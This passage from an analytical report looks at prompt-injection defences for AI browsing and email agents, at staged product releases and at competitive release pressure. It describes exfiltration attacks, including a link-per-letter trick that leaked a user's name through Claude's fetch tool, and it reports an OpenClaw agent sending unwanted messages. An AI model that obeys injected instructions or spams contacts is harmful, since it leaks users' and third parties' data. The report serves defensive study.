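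*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark paper, reports less encouraging results. It adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command-line shell, and tested each control on five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Neither control reduced attacks by a clearly measurable amount, and Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which usefulness was measured. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

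One possible reason is that a shell command can do almost anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent restricted to finding and moving files, which an attacker could still use to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. A rule that permits "move" gives little protection unless it also controls which files the agent moves and where. These designs therefore protect best when each tool does one narrow thing and its developer has written an accurate policy for it.

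Even a correct policy doesn't protect the user from false information, such as a forged account number. If the agent only reports the number and the user makes the payment, no tool call violates the policy. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's answers as a lower-consequence outcome that its rule doesn't cover. That is reasonable for a wrong restaurant address, but a false account number could cost the user as much as a hijacked payment.

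### What companies have put into products

The simplest restriction on a browsing agent is to keep it out of the user's accounts. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in Atlas, and Meta recommends a similar setup for agents that research the open web, using a sandboxed browser with no saved sessions. A hijacked agent then can't steal the user's email, though it could still leak whatever the user put in the request. An agent restricted this way can still compare products, but it can't check an order or answer a message.

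Blocking whole categories of site is a narrower limit. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic barred Claude from some categories, including financial services. Its current extension only asks first on financial sites. Chrome also asks before its agent visits sites listed as sensitive, such as those that handle banking or medical information. Such lists protect the obvious targets, but a mailbox can be just as valuable to a thief because it receives password resets for other accounts.

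Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for each task. In the design Parker describes, a gating function chooses the relevant sites and sorts them into a read-only set and a read-writable set, where the agent can also click and type. Suppose the agent is collecting ingredients from a recipe site and adding them to a basket at a grocer's. A hostile comment under the recipe might get it to add the wrong food, but shouldn't be able to send it to the user's bank. A version of the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that checks the agent's actions, vets each new site first. The agent also can't see frames that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements.

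Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, which may be why its agent could still read frames from other sites in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

Parker credits CaMeL and the dual-LLM design as partial inspirations. Like CaMeL's planner, Chrome's critic and gating functions don't read web pages, but Chrome's planner does. Reading pages lets the agent change course when a page has unexpected content, which CaMeL's fixed program makes difficult. It also makes Chrome's protection depend partly on how accurate the critic and gating functions are.

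Limiting which sites an agent can access does little to protect webmail. A stranger's email, the user's private mail and the "send" button are all on the same site, so an agent that can answer one message can reach everything else there. In that case, Chrome has to rely on the critic, its injection classifier and confirmation requests.

In August 2026 Berschadski told businesses that an employee's agent can't access or export data unless the employee is authorised to. This is a sensible minimum, but an attacker could still trick the agent into misusing the access the employee does have. The privilege-drop rule would reduce the agent's access while it reads a stranger's text. Berschadski gives no attack success rates for Chrome's design, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions achieve.

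OpenAI offers a stronger restriction called Lockdown Mode, which reached eligible personal accounts in June 2026. It uses fixed rules to disable tools that could carry data out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

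Jungco reports in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* that Lockdown Mode also restricts agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users and aims it at people who face unusual risks. Willison praises the design, but infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

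Fixed rules can also leave gaps. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that had come from its search tool, so that an attacker couldn't make Claude send out stolen data by writing it into a new address. But the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem, then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This blocked the attack permanently, which retraining a model can't guarantee, but it also removed a useful ability.

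### Is a safe agent one that does little?

One objection to limiting access is that people want agents to act on what they read, and a restricted agent often can't. Ma and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They sorted tasks by how much the user relied on untrusted content to specify the agent's actions. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request specified no action, as in "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list". It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more specific kinds of request.

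Progent, ROPE and a similar system called DRIFT held the rate to 11% or less for every kind of request. But for many of the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT limited the agent to read-only tools, so it couldn't do anything harmful for an attacker or do what the user wanted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email. They think a flexible plan, fixed in advance, would leave most uses of an email assistant intact, because untrusted text should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. This is a judgement about design, unsupported by measurements. The *AutoDojo* tests don't directly contradict it, because they covered areas such as banking, travel and shopping but had no set of tasks devoted to email.

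Whether CaMeL's loss of usefulness is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and what they cost. Let v be the value of a completed task, L the loss from a successful attack, and a the share of tasks in which the agent meets an injection. Using the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL is worthwhile if

a × (0.347 − 0.003) × L > (0.632 − 0.281) × v

which means that L must be slightly more than v ÷ a. Suppose one task in 10,000 meets an injection and a completed task is worth 50 cents, both invented figures. A successful attack would then have to cost more than about $5,100. Progent's results with GPT-4o-mini, counting its largest loss of usefulness, bring the threshold down to about $780.

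Someone who uses an agent to order groceries might reasonably refuse CaMeL on these terms. A lawyer probably shouldn't, because a stolen mailbox could cost far more than $5,100 and an attacker targeting the lawyer can raise the chance of theft well above one in 10,000. The calculation also leaves out losses to the people whose messages are in the mailbox, which the user may not consider. The usefulness figures come from fairly weak models, so a newer one might lose less usefulness by writing better programs, or be harder to fool in the first place.

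Anthropic is relying more on that last possibility. It commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code 720 times across 72 scenarios, and no attack succeeded against its three newest models with auto mode on. One of its staff wrote that Anthropic should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that auto mode could catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions have the agent run a malicious program. As with Anthropic's browser tests, the true success rate could still be above zero, here up to about 4%, and these attacks targeted a programming agent rather than a browsing or email agent.

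Much of the lost usefulness comes from applying one set of restrictions to every job. An agent can research the web while logged out, summarise a mailbox without being able to send email, and work in a company's internal systems without reading anything from outside. Meta also allows an agent's restrictions to change within a session. For example, the agent can browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

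Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Clearing an inbox overnight is one example. A restricted agent could still read, summarise and label new mail and draft replies, leaving the user to send the replies and delete unwanted mail in the morning. If it also couldn't load outside images or links, an attacker who fooled it might mislabel a bill, tamper with a draft or add a false sentence to the summary, but couldn't forward the mailbox while the user slept.

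## Do research previews, waitlists and opt-in settings limit the exposure?

A company can also limit how many people use an agent while its defences are still weak. In a staged release, the product starts with few users or few powers, and the company widens access later. A small first group limits the total damage. The company can also choose people who understand the risk, train its models on the attacks that occur, and withdraw the product without disappointing millions of customers.

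### What each restriction changes

The number of successful attacks to expect over some period is roughly

E = U × T × m × s

where U is the number of users, T is the number of tasks each gives the agent, m is the chance that a task meets an injection, and s is the chance that the injection succeeds.

Waitlists, high prices and opt-in settings lower U. Daily limits lower T. Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic* reports that auto browse, Chrome's agent, accepts up to 20 multi-step requests a day from subscribers to Google's AI Pro plan and up to 200 from Ultra subscribers. Blocking risky sites lowers m, and better models, classifiers and confirmation requests lower s. Turning away people with sensitive accounts reduces the average loss from a successful attack, though it doesn't change any of the four variables.

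Growth can quickly cancel out better defences. Anthropic's pilot of Claude in Chrome began with 1,000 users and an attack success rate of 11.2%. If T and m stay the same, the expected number of successful attacks is the same for 10,000 users at 1.12%. The Chrome Web Store lists about seven million users for ChatGPT's extension, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. With that many users, the rate would have to be 0.0016% to keep the number of successful attacks the same. The benefits also grow with the number of users, so this doesn't justify keeping a product small forever.

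A waitlist doesn't reduce the risk to each person admitted, which depends on T, m and s. It may also make the product look safer than it is, because m could rise once the product is popular enough to attract attackers.

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic widened access to its extension in steps. The 2025 dates come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who had access | What Claude could newly do |
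|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and navigate |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Keep working on long tasks when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | All Max subscribers on the waitlist | Work across several tabs at once |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Run scheduled tasks; carry out an approved plan without asking again |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | Repeat a workflow the user has recorded |
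| 2026 | All paid plans, as "generally available" | Act without approval when a classifier judges the action safe |

At first, Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Before releasing the extension more widely, it wanted to "learn how to get these percentages much closer to zero".

Three weeks later, ten times as many people had access, and after 34 days Anthropic had cleared the waitlist. The September release notes describe new features but give no attack success rate or other evidence that safety measures had improved enough to offset the increase in users. Anthropic could fairly say that this was still the pilot, since it had promised to expand gradually as those measures improved.

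Anthropic also couldn't have learned much about attackers in three weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 1,000 testers gave Claude ten tasks a day and one task in 100,000 encountered an injection. The whole group would have encountered about two injections in three weeks, and most likely neither would have worked. A trial of that size is too small to measure how often criminals attack, though it can show what people ask for and which safeguards get in their way.

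In November Anthropic reported a lower attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the earlier 11.2%, though the tests differed. At 1.4%, 8,000 users can expect as many successful attacks as the first 1,000 could at 11.2%, and Anthropic had passed 8,000 users in September. The 1.4% figure also covered only Opus 4.5, and users of the extension could instead choose Sonnet 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, which had become the default in October.

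VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* quotes Anthropic as saying it was ready for the December expansion "after months of real-world testing", but the quoted statement gives no results. The November safeguards later did badly against stronger attacks, so subscribers who joined that winter had less protection than the 1.4% figure suggested.

By the time Anthropic declared the extension generally available, its newest models, with safeguards, stopped nearly all of the stronger attacks. That is easily the best evidence in the sequence, but general availability made nobody newly eligible, because every paying customer had been able to use the extension since December. It mainly changed the label and let Claude act with fewer approvals.

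Nearly every expansion of access also gave Claude more power or less supervision. Scheduled tasks raise T. Approving a whole plan at once probably raises s, because the user has fewer chances to stop an attack. If successful attacks had become more common after 24 November, Anthropic would have had trouble telling whether the new users or the new powers were responsible. Adding users and powers at separate times would have made the cause easier to identify.

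Automatic approval is the default for consumers in late 2026, even though Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* calls the product "still risky". But on Enterprise plans, the extension stays off until an administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

Consumers may soon have fewer opt-in steps. Anthropic is adding a browser to its desktop app that needs no separate installation. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, will use that browser by default for anyone who doesn't already have the extension. On Enterprise plans, the built-in browser is off by default.

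### OpenAI, Perplexity and Google

OpenAI began with a narrow release. Its *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a browsing agent in January 2025 as a "research preview" for Pro subscribers in the United States, who paid $200 a month. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that OpenAI planned to include the $20 Plus plan "in the months ahead". OpenAI then added Pro subscribers in more countries, though at first not in the EU, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Rolls Out Operator, Its Advanced AI Agent, To ChatGPT Pro Users*. In July 2025 it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it opened to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers. Enterprise and education customers got access on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

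Atlas had a much wider initial release. OpenAI offered the browser to consumers worldwide on Mac computers at its launch on 21 October 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). The built-in agent was "in preview" for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, with no waitlist. OpenAI did prevent the agent from downloading files or running code in the browser.

OpenAI gave businesses and consumers different advice about Atlas. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* described the browser as generally available for consumers but in beta for businesses. It told businesses not to use Atlas with "regulated, confidential, or production data" and recommended a small pilot group with non-sensitive test data. Consumers could import their saved passwords and browsing history when they first opened Atlas. The warning to businesses had much to do with missing certifications and audit logs, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI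 thought business data was in more danger than consumer data. But consumers also have confidential email, and they have no security team to run a pilot for them.

Atlas was off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it, but on by default for customers with the cheaper Business plan.

Since October 2026, customers on every ChatGPT plan have been able to use ChatGPT's Chrome extension, a replacement for Atlas, to act on sites where they are logged in. The extension can also download files, which Atlas's agent couldn't do at launch. Users have to install it and select it in a chat. Administrators can set rules for a whole company or a chosen group, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*.

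Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 only for subscribers to its Max plan, then added Pro subscribers and people from a waitlist, according to Sakshi Post's *Perplexity’s AI Browser Comet Expands to Pro Plan Users in India*. By October 2025 nobody needed a Max subscription, according to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet*. A business version followed in March 2026, as reported in t3n's *Comet Enterprise gestartet* (2026). Comet is still on sale, but since September 2026 users have had to spend credits to let the agent control the browser. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) describes a backlash from Pro subscribers. The charge probably lowers T, although Perplexity's motive may well have been money. The backlash suggests that removing powers for safety reasons could be hard once customers have paid for them.

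Google has moved more slowly with auto browse. In spring 2026, while Google was bringing Chrome's AI assistant to seven more countries, auto browse was still "in testing" and limited to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States (The Indian Express, *Google brings Gemini-powered Chrome experience to 7 more countries*). It reached American Android phones in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*) and India in October. In December Google extended it to subscribers on the cheaper AI Plus plan in those two countries, though it sells that plan in more than 160 (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

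Google let Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps working after the user closes the laptop, use Chrome's logins and saved passwords. Spark needs the user's permission for this and hands control back to the user before payments, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*.

### Did anyone set a condition and meet it?

A staged release can be a safety measure or just a gradual product launch. To tell which, we can ask whether the company stated in advance a condition for widening access, whether outsiders could measure it, and whether the company met it.

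| Product | Status in late 2026 | Condition stated? | Measurable? | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | On all paid plans | Yes, rates "much closer to zero" | Only loosely | Not shown in September 2025; arguably in November; yes by general availability, on the test then in use |
| Operator | Part of ChatGPT agent since July 2025 | Platformer reported only a timetable | No | Can't be judged |
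| Atlas | Retired | None in the launch post | No | Can't be judged |
| Comet | On sale | None reported | No | Can't be judged |
| Chrome's auto browse | Paid plans in the US and India | None reported | No | Can't be judged |

Anthropic set its condition without specifying a number or a test, so it could largely decide for itself when the condition was met. Before the pilot began, its safeguards had already cut the success rate on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic could have chosen that test and claimed to meet the condition on the first day. To its credit, it didn't, and it later replaced its main test with a harder one. But customers had to rely on Anthropic's good faith because the condition was so loose.

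The other companies may well have had internal thresholds. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the companies met them or lowered them as launch approached.

### Is "preview" just a disclaimer?

A sceptic could say companies call an agent a preview so that customers can't complain when it goes wrong, and Atlas fits this description fairly well. The preview label on its agent changed none of the factors in the formula, since every Plus, Pro and Business subscriber with a suitable Mac could use it immediately. OpenAI told them to "weigh the tradeoffs" themselves. Anthropic's labels don't closely match who has access either. Its safety guide still described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser" in November 2026, after the company had announced its general availability.

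Other previews restrict who can use them. In November 2026, Perplexity launched a research preview of Teammates, agents that take over ongoing work such as monitoring bug reports. Sugue (2026), in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, reports that only individual Max subscribers have access and business plans don't include it by default.

The companies say that limited use teaches them things they can't learn in a laboratory. Anthropic expected its pilot to reveal unsafe behaviour and attack patterns missing from controlled tests, and wanted to design better permission controls around how people actually worked. This is a good reason for a pilot, but it would be more persuasive if the companies published what they found. When OpenAI announced the end of Atlas, it thanked users who "took a leap of faith" and had taught it how agents could improve browsing and work. The statement,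 as quoted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, did not mention attacks.

Learning from limited use also can't justify opening an agent to millions of people on the first day and calling that a preview.

Price is a poor way to choose testers. The Max plan cost $100 or $200 a month, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. People who pay that much are probably keen and may use the agent heavily, which helps a company learn quickly. But they don't necessarily understand prompt injection, and many of them presumably have work accounts that are valuable to attackers. Anthropic asked people with sensitive setups not to take part, but this precaution depends on testers judging their own accounts correctly.

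### People who never opted in

Someone who joins a waitlist, reads a warning and installs an extension has chosen to take part, even if they don't fully understand the risks. A waitlist also limits how many of the people who write to testers are exposed, but those people haven't consented. In a hypothetical pilot with 1,000 testers, each with messages from 200 people in their mailbox, up to 200,000 people who had never heard of the pilot could be exposed.

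Anthropic's safety guide strongly advises against using Claude on sites "containing personal information of others", and warns that the screenshots Claude takes may show other people's private information. The automatic check on Claude's actions also has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy. Yet the September 2025 release notes promote Claude's ability to navigate Gmail and Slack, where nearly everything on the screen comes from other people, so a user who strictly followed the advice could hardly use Claude on either.

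Website owners haven't opted in either, and some have the means to object. Punto Informatico reports that Amazon won an injunction against the use of Comet for online purchases, but a court later suspended it pending an appeal.

A company can't realistically get consent from everyone who has ever emailed its testers. At least until it had evidence that its defences worked, it could keep early versions of an agent out of real mailboxes and give testers accounts filled with invented messages, much as OpenAI advised businesses to do with Atlas. The company would learn less about how people handle their own mail, but only people who had agreed to the risk would be exposed to it.

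## Does competition push companies to release before the defences are ready?

A company that keeps its agent out of real mailboxes until its defences improve may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. According to the competition argument, fear of losing customers makes a company release an agent earlier, or with wider powers, than it would if its rivals waited. Showing that companies compete and that they release agents with known weaknesses doesn't prove this, since a company with no rivals might have released the same agent just as early because it thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

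### Two companies deciding whether to wait

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a browsing agent that attackers can still fool. Each can release its agent now or wait for better defences. The table gives invented payoffs, with company A's first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait, because they share the market for a safer product. A company that releases alone wins customers but bears some of their losses from attacks, so its payoff is 3. A company that waits while its rival releases gets nothing, because the rival has already signed up the customers.

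If A thinks B will wait with probability p, it expects 4p from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) from releasing. Waiting is better only if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

So if A sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will release, A releases, although both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Extra rivals make waiting harder. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds A needs to wait, assuming that an early release by any one rival hurts A as much as B's would.

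If the payoff for releasing alone were 5 instead of 3, A would do better by releasing whether or not B did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and even a firm promise from B to wait wouldn't give A a reason to wait. If a company gained almost nothing by releasing first, neither game would describe its situation well.

### What is a browser worth?

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, it wrote that the browser is where "all of your work, tools, and context come together", and that building its own browser brought the company closer to a "super-assistant". An assistant that sees what a person reads and buys can learn a lot about them, and the company that makes the browser can decide which assistant people see first.

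Companies can also make money from advertising and shopping. eMarketer's *Chrome market share Trends & Statistics* advises brands to treat Chrome as their default hub for advertising, search and AI-enabled commerce. *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026), an account of the end of Atlas by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, points out that customers are slow to change browsers because they have to move their passwords and payment details.

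That reluctance protects Chrome more than its challengers. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare data to put Chrome at 68.6% of human web traffic, Safari at 17.8% and Edge at 6.9%. According to 极客公园, all AI browsers together had less than 1%, and Chrome's share hardly moved in the 292 days between Atlas's launch and closure. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) concludes that the separate AI browser was the wrong format, although its functions survived.

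Releasing an AI browser early therefore seems to have gained companies very little. Competition could still have pushed them to do it, because they had to decide before they knew this, and headlines in October 2025 were calling Atlas a "Chrome killer". A belief that the winner will take the market can hurry a company just as much when it is mistaken. But a company that now says it can't wait has a weaker excuse than it had in 2025.

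### Motives and dates

The plainest statement about motive comes from Franziska Roesner, who is outside the companies. She told the University of Washington that they "are pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure". She had discussed her findings with people at Google, Microsoft and Brave, so she may know more than most, but she didn't attribute the remark to any of them.

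极客公园 reports that when word spread of OpenAI's plans for a browser, many teams at large and small companies brought their own launches forward so that OpenAI wouldn't overshadow them. This fits the argument that competition speeds up releases, but the report doesn't name the teams or say whether they skipped any security work.

Executives have talked about the importance of agents without saying that a rival made them release one too soon. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that agents run on. In a 2026 speech quoted in flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, he said every company "needs to have an OpenClaw strategy", referring to an open-source agent that had recently become popular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "code red" in late 2025, but Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, links it to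 OpenAI having too many separate products.

The policy writer Dean W. Ball, whom Willison quotes, says developers recover much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before others catch up, so every week of delay costs them some of that income. Ball was writing about delaying a whole model, though. Holding back only an agent should cost much less, because the company can still sell its newest model as a chatbot without giving it access to people's email.

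The rest of the case for competitive pressure is inferred from release dates. Comet came out in July 2025, Anthropic's pilot began in August and Atlas followed in October. Competition would produce this pattern, but so would several companies working independently with models that had only recently become good enough to operate a browser. Trail of Bits describes the "rapid, bolt-on integration" of agents into browsers, which suggests haste but doesn't explain it. A launch record showing that managers brought a release forward or dropped a test after hearing of a rival's plans would be better evidence, but such records rarely become public outside a lawsuit.

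### Companies that held back

Companies haven't all released similar agents at about the same time, which suggests that competition leaves them some choice. Anthropic started with 1,000 users. Google offered auto browse only in the United States for months. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* reports that in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, the agents in Edge, Firefox and Brave had much more limited features than the one in Atlas.

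Google risked little by waiting, since most people already use its browser. That can't explain why Microsoft's Edge, with about 7% of traffic, and Mozilla's Firefox, with less, also waited. Microsoft and Mozilla may have been careful, or their agents may have been behind schedule, but both stayed in business without matching Atlas.

Companies also compete on safety. Anthropic publishes its attack success rates, Google has described Chrome's defences in detail, and Brave publicised a flaw in Comet. Claw Times reports that Anthropic presents Claude as a safer alternative to OpenClaw because users must authorise each application separately. If customers could judge such claims, competition would push companies to improve their defences.

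Most customers can't tell whether an agent is secure, and a company can advertise security it doesn't have. In February 2026, the founder of AI.com, Kris Marszalek, promoted his site as the first easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors could only reserve a username. Customers can easily tell whether an agent can book a flight, so a company gets credit for new powers much sooner than for added protection. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that the more access people give these agents, "the more fun and interesting they're going to be", but also the more dangerous.

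### OpenClaw as a test

Defenders of release sometimes argue that restraint by careful companies only sends users to less protected tools. The AI agent OpenClaw offers a partial test of this claim. It runs on the user's computer, takes orders through apps such as WhatsApp, and can clear an inbox or check in for a flight (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The programmer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025, and within three months it had 196,000 GitHub stars, which programmers use to mark projects they like.

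Stars measure interest better than use. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that the security firm Censys found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) gives later counts of 135,000 and 63,070. These figures don't count users, because a properly configured copy shouldn't be visible from outside.

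OpenClaw's early security record was poor:

- ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious add-ons, called skills, in under a week. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media.
- Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, according to the security firm Adversa AI. The firm also describes a flaw that let an attacker take over a copy of OpenClaw after one click by its user, and notes that the program stored passwords and keys as plain text.
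- One user reported that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage.

Most of these are ordinary security failures that would have been dangerous even without prompt injection. They show that OpenClaw exposed people to more kinds of attack than the companies' agents did, but not how much more often a prompt injection in an email would succeed against it.

People wanted these agents despite the risks. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* reports that most users knew about them. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, wrote that "the demand is real" and that nobody had yet built a convincingly safe version. One agent he describes bought its owner a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Some people bought a separate computer to protect their main one, but then connected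 the agent to their private email.

According to Artificial Ignorance, Anthropic began suspending accounts that used Claude through OpenClaw, apparently because it preferred people to use its own products, but OpenClaw's adoption didn't slow. That fits the argument that restraint fails, although users could connect OpenClaw to another company's model.

However, OpenClaw spread after the companies had already released their agents. By January 2026, Comet and Atlas were available and every paying Claude customer could use the Chrome extension. People who chose OpenClaw wanted an agent with fewer limits. A company could win them back by removing its own limits, but its product would lose much of the protection that made it the better choice.

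The argument also depends on how many people switch. Suppose a company withholds its agent, a share x of its would-be users install a less protected one, and that one is k times as dangerous per user. Withholding the agent increases total harm only if

x × k > 1

If one person in 50 would switch to OpenClaw when companies hold back their agents, OpenClaw must be more than 50 times as dangerous for holding back to increase the total harm. In early 2026 the share who would switch was probably small, since installing OpenClaw took some technical skill and one of its maintainers warned beginners not to use it. The share may have grown since. TechSpot reports that version 2.0, released in August, is easier to set up and handles passwords better, but still leaves sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, off by default. In TechSpot's opinion, most people have moved on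 to agents that do 80% of the work inside apps they already pay for. If so, the companies' products draw people away from OpenClaw, which is the best argument for releasing them.

### How the large companies responded

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 and promised to keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project. Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". He also called joining OpenAI the fastest way to bring agents to everyone.

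The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents* (2026) reports that Meta had tried to hire him too. Meta then worked on its own agent, Hatch, and trained it on simulated versions of sites such as DoorDash and Reddit. Google closed its experimental browsing agent, Project Mariner, in May. It had reportedly already moved staff from that project to work on a competitor to OpenClaw. Google employees were testing a personal agent called Remy. Nvidia launched NemoClaw, a related product for businesses, according to The Information.

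This is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than the launch dates of 2025, because Google reportedly reassigned people in response to a particular rival. But it shows only that priorities changed, not that anyone lowered a safety standard. A careful company would use simulated websites like Meta's and employee trials like Google's before a release. The rival was also a free program that one man had started, so it would not have been prevented even if the five companies discussed earlier had agreed to wait.

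### What could change the incentives

A shared test would let companies earn customers by being safer. VentureBeat found that no two companies currently measure the same thing. In a shared test, outside attackers would get the same number of attempts at each company's finished product, including its safeguards, and publish the results before launch. The attacks would have to change each time, or companies would learn to pass an old test.

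Liability changes the payoffs directly. Suppose each company in the game expects to pay a cost c for harm caused by an early release. A then waits if

p > (2 − c) / 3

At c = 1, a one-in-three chance that B will wait is enough for A to wait. Once c is above 2, A waits whatever B does, even in the prisoner's dilemma version. But the cost only has this effect if the company expects to pay it, and people whose mail an agent has leaked will often be unable to prove it.

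Large customers already have some influence, since a big employer can refuse to buy until it gets the logs and controls it wants. Anthropic's extension and OpenAI's Atlas were both off by default on Enterprise plans, but individual subscribers didn't get that protection. Consumers would need somebody to bargain for them, such as an app store or a consumer organisation.

Companies could also jointly commit to a standard that an agent must meet before release. This may be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to wait if the others do, provided each can check that the others comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still be tempted to cheat, because releasing early would benefit it whatever the others did. An agreement among competitors to withhold products could break competition law, so a common safety standard would probably be easier to defend than a common launch date.

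A commitment about what agents may do by default would be the easiest to check. For example, the companies could agree that no consumer email agent will send messages unattended unless the user has turned that feature on. Anyone with a subscription could check whether a company had complied, without knowing its agent's attack success rate.

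## What happened when earlier software shipped with known security weaknesses?

Companies that release agents despite prompt injection can argue that software makers have always sold products with security flaws. OpenAI's Stuckey made a similar point when he compared today's situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s. Four earlier weaknesses, in website databases, Office documents, browser plug-ins and processors, show how such releases turned out.

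### SQL injection had a fix that developers ignored

The first public discussion of SQL injection was in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered* identifies the writer as Jeff Forristal, who recalled that few websites used full SQL databases at the time. His warning therefore came before most of the vulnerable websites existed.

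Some developers tried to protect their sites by cleaning up whatever visitors typed. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, call this approach brittle and easy to bypass. A complete fix was available by 2004, when the database program MySQL introduced prepared statements, which keep a visitor's text out of the command.

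SQL injection attacks kept growing after the weakness was known. David C puts their peak around 2010, when few of the many sites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. The Pwnie Awards, a set of security prizes, cited reports that automated attacks had compromised more than half a million websites in a single year. CISA and the FBI say the flaw has persisted because developers were inattentive.

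SQL injection continued to cause serious harm long after its peak. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used it to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people. By then, MySQL had offered prepared statements, a defence against SQL injection, for 19 years.

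David C writes that better defaults have made SQL injection rare in websites. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. The ranking draws on 39,080 reports of flaws in all kinds of software, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). It doesn't measure how many websites are vulnerable, so both may be right.

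### Office macros needed a new default

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. It can automate tedious work, such as unmerging every merged cell in a spreadsheet. Ducklin explains in *Office macro security* that a macro can also start when someone opens the file, run other programs and connect to the internet. An early macro virus, Concept, appeared in 1995, and criminals have used Office files to spread malware since the 1990s.

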